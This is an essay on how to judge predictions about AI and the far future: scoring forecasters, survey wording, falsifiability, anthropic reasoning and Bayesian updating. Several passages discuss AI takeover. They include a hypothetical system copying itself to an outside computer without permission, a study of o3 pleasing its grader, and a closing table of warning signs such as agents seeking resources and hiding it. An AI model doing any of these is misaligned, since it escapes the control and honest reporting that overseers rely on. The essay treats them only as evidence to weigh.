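| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Another group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Later volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The volunteers' grades for 2009 come from *Assessing Kurzweil*, and those for 2019 from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019*.

Vague wording explains much of the gap. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. A reader in 1999 who had pictured a computer sewn into a jacket would have marked it false. *Kurzweil's predictions*, another independent check, found that he had read nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour.

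Graders also have to decide what counts as one prediction. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil had earlier counted 108 predictions in the same book and rated 89 of them entirely correct. The volunteers worked from a list of 172. One passage predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel but said that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so half of the passage counted as correct even though its only interesting claim was wrong.

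Hindsight makes it hard to know how much credit a correct prediction deserves, because things that surprised people in 1999 may look obvious now. The volunteers may also have been uncharitable, or unaware of technology that already existed. Even when the grading is fair, accuracy alone can mislead. Luu's *Futurist predictions* scored Kurzweil at 7% on a list of predictions from Wikipedia, and the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%. Caplan mostly bet against other people's bold claims, a strategy that usually wins but wouldn't help anyone foresee a big change.

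Kurzweil has had some successes. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. His prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 looks far more plausible now than it did in 1999. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil's predictions had been much better on software than on hardware and biology.

His predictions about lifespan fit that view. As Luu recounts, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, 15 years later, he had pushed the date back about 18 years, to 2029. His record therefore gives some support to his forecasts about AI, but very little to his forecast of nanobots in the brain.

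### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It described each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and judged 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong. The share judged right fell from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024.

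In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted that by 2023 AI revenue would be high enough to pay back training costs within a year or so. He also predicted roughly the right amount of computing power for the largest training run of 2024. Neither was a safe guess at the time. But one person graded Kokotajlo's predictions in about an hour, relying mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*.

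*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) goes through the later years with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had predicted that by 2025 companies would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering. He also foresaw agents that could use a computer and run for long periods, although he thought companies would train them on video games, which they mostly didn't.

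His worst misses were about politics and factories. He expected AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate political camps, and new chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024. *Introducing AI 2027* adds that he predicted US limits on chip exports to China would start in mid-2024, but they began in late 2022. He also underestimated chatbot use, predicting hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026, when there are now more than a billion.

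Kokotajlo admits that he was lucky to get so many of the exact years right. Selection is also a problem, because people remember the scenario that came true and forget the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people had written scenarios in 2021 and each had a 1% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one would succeed is about 87%.

*AI 2027* is less open to this objection because it was famous before anyone could check its predictions. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that, on the measures with numerical predictions, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. The forecasters were grading themselves here too, but the result was unfavourable to them. The year they graded included none of the scenario's most dramatic events.

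### Forecasts that AI would stall

In 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, about the method behind today's AI. Williams, a sceptic himself, thinks responsible sceptics should avoid such confident predictions, and that the record on capabilities seems to favour the people he calls crazy. The title was clearly wrong as a description of 2022, because the same basic method has since produced agents that finish long software jobs. It is harder to refute as a forecast because it gave no date, so someone could still insist that the wall is a little further on. Kurzweil's vaguer predictions are hard to refute for the same reason.

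Larson's statement that nobody knows a path to human-level AI wasn't a forecast with a date either. He also gave examples of language that he said models would fail to understand. Those predictions were easier to check, and they have held up poorly.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has been much more careful. On 1 January 2018 he published tables of dated predictions, and he has reviewed them every New Year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) covers what he nearly got wrong and what he missed, and adds new predictions about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and language models. He grades himself, but anyone can check his grades against the original predictions.

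Later that year he retired the old tables, explaining in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that few dates were left and that many things had gone in directions nobody expected. Even on the best scorecards, a forecaster can answer every question correctly and still miss the most important development, because nobody thought to include it in 2018.

Forecasts that AI will fail at a particular task can go out of date quickly. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions of what AI would not do that year. One was that AI without special help wouldn't play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, probably close to a ten-year-old's time.

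### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best comparison so far comes from a tournament that scored many people on the same questions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other.

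By mid-2025, the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
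| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a true probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 tries. On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, which is better but still very bad. The four failures aren't independent, though, because language models improved faster than people expected, and anyone who missed that was likely to get all four wrong.

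Superforecasters have underestimated AI in other contests too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated AI systems' scores on tests such as MATH. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had corrected for this, but the superforecasters had not.

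The tournament's participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The chip factories Kokotajlo predicted also came late. Forecasters may often underestimate how long it takes to build things, but a few examples can't establish that.

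Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

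Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with what they believed about long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The organisers had hoped that accuracy would show whose views about extinction to trust. If the best forecasters had all thought the risk was tiny, that would have been a reason to worry less.

This result undermines arguments from reputation. Sceptics can't dismiss the danger just because superforecasters do, and worried experts can't cite their better scores on AI questions as proof that their fears are right. But the result doesn't show that all estimates of extinction risk are equally good, or that the risk is small. The participants were similar in skill, which makes a correlation hard to find. Most of the 38 questions had little to do with AI takeover, and guessing a test score three years ahead may take different abilities from judging what a superintelligence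 would do.

In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. The two groups looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

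### Forecasts for 2025

People who expect fast progress have done well on some short-term questions. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most came through social media or an AI newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

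| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
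| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters' predictions of test scores were mostly close, and their big misses were underestimates. They were much worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. Revenue was almost twice as high as they expected, and public concern was less than a third as high. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

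We can't conclude that these people are better forecasters than the superforecasters of 2022, because they were looking one year ahead instead of three and already knew about ChatGPT. Someone can also predict next year's test scores very well without knowing how much those scores matter. Within the group, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

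### What surveys of experts can tell us

Surveys show what experts believe, but most of their answers can't be checked for decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), one of the largest, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or journals. About 15% of those invited took part. The rest may have had different views, and we don't know in which direction.

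The answers depended heavily on the wording. The researchers' combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they put the same chance for every *occupation* at 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, a gap of 69 years makes little sense. Quoting only one of these dates can make the same researchers sound excited or unimpressed.

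The questions about extinction had a similar problem. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other researchers were asked how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first and can't be more likely, so the figures don't reflect a careful calculation.

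The Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in 2023 that asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X". Many people seem to have no settled probability in mind for such an event, so their answers depend on how the question is asked.

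The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In its first report, the Institute misreported the answers to an important question. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would later choose each of three descriptions of AI progress by 2030, from slow to rapid, but the Institute presented these estimates as the probability of each outcome. Someone who is 90% sure that progress will be moderate might expect only 60% of the panel to describe it that way. According to the comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the report after a reader complained.

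Asking the same people again can at least show whether events change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026 the panel gave new dates for AGI and, for the first time, revisited a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panellists also forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. In a later round, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people, future losses from cybercrime, and when a major government would restrict the release of a model. The forecasts about time horizons and cybercrime can be scored long before the forecast about deaths.

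## How can a claim be judged before it can be tested?

People who predict that machines will one day take control may never find out that they were wrong, because they can always answer that the day hasn't come yet. Forecasts of AI's time horizon, by contrast, will be tested within a year or two.

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in his essay *Science*, traces his answer to this problem to 1919, when he told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child's case. Adler immediately explained it by feelings of inferiority, though he had never seen the child. Popper realised that Adler's theory could explain any behaviour. A man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who risks his life to save the child could both be said to need to prove to themselves that they dare to do it. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars near the Sun would appear slightly out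 of place during an eclipse. The astronomers who checked in 1919 might have found no such shift, which would have counted against the theory.

Popper concluded that a theory isn't scientific if no conceivable event could refute it. He called it "a typical soothsayer's trick" to make predictions so vague that they can hardly fail. He accepted that pseudo-scientific claims sometimes happen to be true. But if a prediction couldn't have failed, events that seem to agree with it don't support it.

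A single machine with human-level intelligence would confirm the prediction that machines will reach that level one day, but no number of failures could refute it. Such a machine would also refute the claim that machines never will, which no number of failures could confirm. Sceptics who say "never" therefore run a bigger risk of being proved wrong than believers who say "one day", unless they redefine intelligence whenever a machine does something new. If both sides set a date, either prediction could be refuted.

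A forecaster who gets a date wrong may still have a good theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. Two of them kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. Another astronomer looked there and found Neptune. The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that if the search had found nothing, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or some other obstacle and kept Newton's theory. A forecaster can likewise explain a missed date, but the explanation should lead to a new prediction that could turn out wrong, as the planet's calculated position could have.

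### Testing the steps

Researchers can test parts of the argument that humanity will permanently lose control to AI, even though they can't run an experiment in which that happens. For example, Højmark and colleagues checked whether training had taught o3 to please its grader. Similarly, researchers can't upload a person, but they can check whether a fly's wiring predicts what the fly does.

An early test of a prediction is useful only if people who reject the prediction would expect a different result. Most sceptics also expect AI to score higher on next year's tests, so higher scores will be weak evidence that AI will take over. A virtual fly that walks convincingly is weak evidence that uploading will work, because the digital sphinx, a virtual fly with a worm's neural network inside it, walked too.

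Success at the early steps also doesn't guarantee success at the last one. Critics of AI have long used the comparison of a monkey that climbs a taller tree every year, getting closer to the moon but never able to reach it that way. Failure at an early step can be more informative. If researchers had complete wiring maps and recordings of a worm's nervous system and still couldn't emulate it after decades of well-funded work, we should doubt that anyone will soon emulate a person.

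### "It has never happened"

The absence of an AI takeover so far may be weaker evidence against a future one than it seems, partly because some disasters would leave nobody alive to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore underestimate how often such disasters happen.

Suppose 100 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption in a given period, and their people have a 10% chance of surviving one. On average, 50 planets have no eruption, five have one that people survive, and 45 lose everybody. People remain on 55 planets to examine the past, but only five of those planets, or 9%, have any trace of an eruption, which is less than a fifth of the true 50% chance.

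Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence. People would survive ten periods only about once in 400 tries if the chance of an eruption were 50% in each period, but about 91% of the time if it were 1%. Surviving ten periods is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out, so the record is a fair guide.

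Thomas seems right about dangers with a long record, such as asteroids and volcanoes. But superintelligence has no such record because nobody has built one, so the lack of a takeover so far isn't evidence that it would be safe. The blogger titotal makes a similar argument in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to the AI we have now.

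The lack of past trials is a better reply to "it has never happened" than the lack of survivors, because it also applies to a takeover that leaves people alive to record it.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Without past cases, it is hard to see where a figure such as "10%" comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on such figures. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify one to a doubter.

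One way to judge a claim before it can be tested is to count similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. For extinction by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use any of these to work out whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

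Scientists can use a tested theory to judge claims about events that have never happened. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often a large one should occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for how technology and governments will develop.

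Narayanan and Kapoor show that ordinary accuracy scores hardly measure skill at judging very rare events, so a forecaster's good record is weak support for such forecasts. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, one of whom never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. If the event doesn't happen, the error adds only 0.0001 to the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart confidently by that score.

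That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. People also disagree about how low an estimate must be to count as optimistic. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that was about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

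Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easier to believe that it could end badly, and people who already fear extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their numbers. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it is a poor way to estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts, but superforecasters have since proved less accurate than the experts at predicting AI's test scores.

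### Can anyone decide without a probability?

The usual reply is that we have to make decisions anyway. Suppose somebody who cares only about the average cost declines to pay £100 to insure against a loss of £10,000. They are acting as if the chance of the loss were below 1%, even if they have never estimated it. A government that lets a company release a powerful model is likewise acting as if the danger were small enough to accept.

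Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* adds that numbers are clearer than words. A space agency might call a crewed landing on Mars by 2050 "unlikely", but its partners may want to act very differently depending on whether that means 5% or 25%. A number also doesn't have to imply much knowledge. Someone can give a 50% chance of heads both for a fair coin and for a coin they know is biased in an unknown direction. They know much more about the first coin, but their best guess is the same.

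The essay's best evidence is that some forecasters are good at one-off events. When the forecasting team Samotsvety gives events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen. This refutes the idea that a probability means nothing without a formula or a long run of identical cases. But we know Samotsvety's numbers are good because people have checked many of them, and nobody can check a set of forecasts about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with the argument in principle, and object only to basing public policy on these particular numbers.

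*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, an essay in Popper's tradition, offers a way to decide without probabilities. People should propose several courses of action, criticise them, and choose the one that best survives criticism. This is good advice, but the criticisms may compete. One critic may object that a policy leaves people exposed to takeover, and another that it delays useful medicines. Deciding which objection is more serious still requires judging how likely each outcome is.

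Narayanan and Kapoor face this problem too. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk, and tell governments to reject them. On AI Snake Oil, the website where their essay appeared, a reader called Aryeh Englander replied that when nobody can say how large the risk is, policies should also work well if it turns out to be high.

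People's decisions can show how much risk they will accept, but not that they have estimated it well. An honest estimate may be a wide range, such as 0.1% to 10%. A policy that makes sense across that whole range is easier to defend than one that makes sense only at 10%.

### Extraordinary claims

Even a rough starting estimate should change when new evidence arrives, and Bayes's rule gives the size of the change. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

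odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody gives a 10% chance to the claim that a new training method makes AI systems seek power. The odds are 1 to 9. Researchers then catch a system copying itself to an outside computer without permission. If there is a 40% chance that they would see this if the claim is true, and a 10% chance if it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4. The new odds are

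(1 ÷ 9) × 4 = 4 ÷ 9

or 4 to 9. That is a probability of 4 ÷ 13, or about 31%. The claim is still probably false, but it deserves much more attention than before.

If the odds had started at one to a million, the same observation would have raised them only to four to a million. For such a claim to become more likely than not, the evidence would have to be more than a million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. This is the mathematics behind the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The rule also explains what was wrong with Adler's confirmations. If a theory fits every possible case equally well, each new case has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes the odds.

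The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in 1979 but didn't define "extraordinary". Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces the idea to eighteenth-century arguments about miracles, especially David Hume's. Hume meant claims that a huge amount of evidence directly contradicts, such as a report that a dead man has come back to life. Deming complains that people now use the saying against claims that are only new or unpopular.

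By that standard, AI takeover isn't extraordinary, because although nobody has seen it, there is no mass of observations of superintelligent machines obeying people. But Deming's standard is too narrow, because a claim can also be unlikely from the start if it requires many things to happen. "AI will take control in 2031 by bribing the staff of power stations" is much less likely than "AI will take control one day", although no observation contradicts either.

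### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose researchers report three cases of systems that copied themselves, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the ratios gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Odds of 1 to 9 then become 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%.

That is correct only if the cases are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that we can multiply this way when one result doesn't change the chance of another, if we suppose a particular hypothesis is true. If all three systems were copies of one model, and the same programming error would have made all of them copy themselves, the second and third cases add almost no evidence and the probability stays near 31%.

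Most real evidence lies in between. If the second case has a ratio of 1.5 once we know about the first, and the third has a ratio of 1.2 once we know about both, the combined ratio is 4 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 7.2, and the probability is about 44%.

Much of the evidence about AI is related in this way. One improvement in training can raise a model's scores on ten tests, and ten colleagues who warn of extinction may all have learned to fear it from the same books. Sceptics can make the same mistake by counting ten errors as separate evidence when all of them come from a model's weakness at processing images. Treating related events as independent can also make a risk look too small, as in the objection to Carlsmith's multiplication.

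### Arguments about history

Bayes's rule doesn't supply the starting odds. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people disagree about AGI largely because they have different views of how technology has developed in the past. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt it. They list three questions that both groups have to answer but that science can't settle:

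- Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could we recognise it if it were?
- How far ahead can anyone usefully predict technology?
- Will technological progress speed up, stay steady or stall?

Kurzweil's dispute with the forecaster Theodore Modis illustrates the third question. Both accept that a single technology usually follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Kurzweil thinks a faster technology replaces each one, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis thinks progress as a whole also follows an S-curve and that we may be near the middle of it. An accelerating curve and an S-curve look much the same up to the middle of the S-curve, so past data can't easily show who is right.

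Both kinds of curve have misled people. The historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal mining and predicted that by 2025 progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but Fisher and Severini report that use has reached about 92% in the United States.

Popper would have said that Kurzweil and Modis both treated a trend as a law. A trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but human society is neither. Nobody can predict a future discovery in detail, because that would mean having already made it. This is a problem both for anyone who extends METR's chart by ten years and for sceptics who are sure that the missing discoveries are far away.

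Fisher and Severini are persuasive about the long run, but their thesis is too strong for the next few years. Researchers can measure whether AI progress is speeding up this year, even if they disagree about the best scale. They can also find out whether a machine does a job without first agreeing on whether it is intelligent. People with opposite views of the Industrial Revolution could still agree on what each of them expects by 2028, and one of them might have to change their mind.

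### Belief and action

People who fear takeover say companies must prove that AI is safe, while sceptics say anyone who predicts a catastrophe must prove that it will happen. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) warn in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes* that people often misapply the burden of proof or use it as a rhetorical trick. In this dispute, both demands for proof confuse what we should believe with what we should do. For example, a driver who thinks there is probably nobody around the next bend may still slow down.

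A safety measure that costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster is worth the money if that chance is above 2%, because halving a 2% chance cuts the expected loss by $1 billion. Someone who gives the disaster a 31% chance should therefore support the measure, even though they think the disaster probably won't happen.

Precaution matters more when a mistake would be permanent. If governments delay a safe technology, they can allow it later, but they couldn't undo a takeover. Popper favoured small reforms because people can see what goes wrong and correct it, but that method fails if the first serious error leaves them unable to correct anything. *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, a comment on the dangers of physics experiments, argues that we should be considerably more averse to risking the whole Earth than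 to a radiation hazard that affects a few people.

If huge losses justify precautions against small chances, they might seem to justify anything. Suppose a stranger asks you for ten dollars and promises to save a trillion lives by magic. You think the chance that this is true is only one in a billion. But a billionth of a trillion is 1,000, so by a simple calculation you should pay, because you would save 1,000 lives on average. If you lower your estimate, the stranger can promise to save more people. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

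Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in longtermist arguments that count everyone who might ever live. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such calculations often ignore other dangers. Suppose humanity will face a 20% chance of extinction in every later century, whatever happens in this one. If it survives this century, it will survive only about four more on average. Preventing extinction now would still save everyone alive, but not the trillions of people in the calculation.

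A 3% chance, the median among the tournament's AI experts, is far higher than one in a billion. People insure their houses against much less likely disasters. The objection is fairer when an argument relies on a very large stake to make up for a probability that nobody can support. One safeguard is to ask whether a policy would still be worthwhile if only people alive today counted and the true risk were near the bottom of the plausible range. Outside testing of powerful models might well meet that standard, because it could also uncover ordinary faults. A worldwide ban on AI research would be much less likely to meet it.

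Acting on a false alarm can also kill people. If AI could have helped doctors find a treatment, some patients would die during an unnecessary pause in AI development. Restricting models that anyone can download would hurt the people who rely on them and leave more power with large companies and governments. A country that gives up nuclear power after an accident may burn more coal instead, and coal smoke kills people. People may also ignore the next warning if the last one was false.

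It may be impossible to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. If companies add safeguards and no takeover follows, the safeguards may have worked or there may never have been any danger. A prediction can also help bring about what it predicts. Fisher and Severini point out that people who think AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to race to build it first, which makes AGI more likely.

Governments can allow for this by starting with cheap, easily reversed measures and saying in advance what evidence would make them go further or stop. Waiting for that evidence is reasonable only if it is likely to arrive in time to act on it.

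### What to watch for

The table suggests which observations to look for next. People on both sides could write down in advance how likely they think each one is, so that neither side can later claim to have expected it all along. None of these observations would show whether an upload is conscious or is the same person as the original.

| Prediction | Next observable step | What would raise confidence | What would lower confidence |
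|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Independent tests of whether AI agents seek money, computing power or copies of themselves that their task doesn't need | Agents from several companies do this after safety training, hide it, and do it more as they become more capable | More capable agents accept shutdown and stay honest even when they think nobody is watching, and researchers can confirm their goals by looking inside them |
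| Merging with machines | An implant user who communicates with a computer far faster than healthy people can by hand or voice | Healthy users solve problems that they couldn't solve with the same AI on a phone, and the implants last for many years | Speeds level off near those of healthy people although implants have many more electrodes |
| Mind uploading | A model built from a scan of one worm or fly that predicts what that particular animal had learned | The model works in new situations, does much better than one with shuffled wiring, and the method also works for a mouse | Every new animal needs its own recordings and adjustments, or its memories depend on details that no scan can capture |
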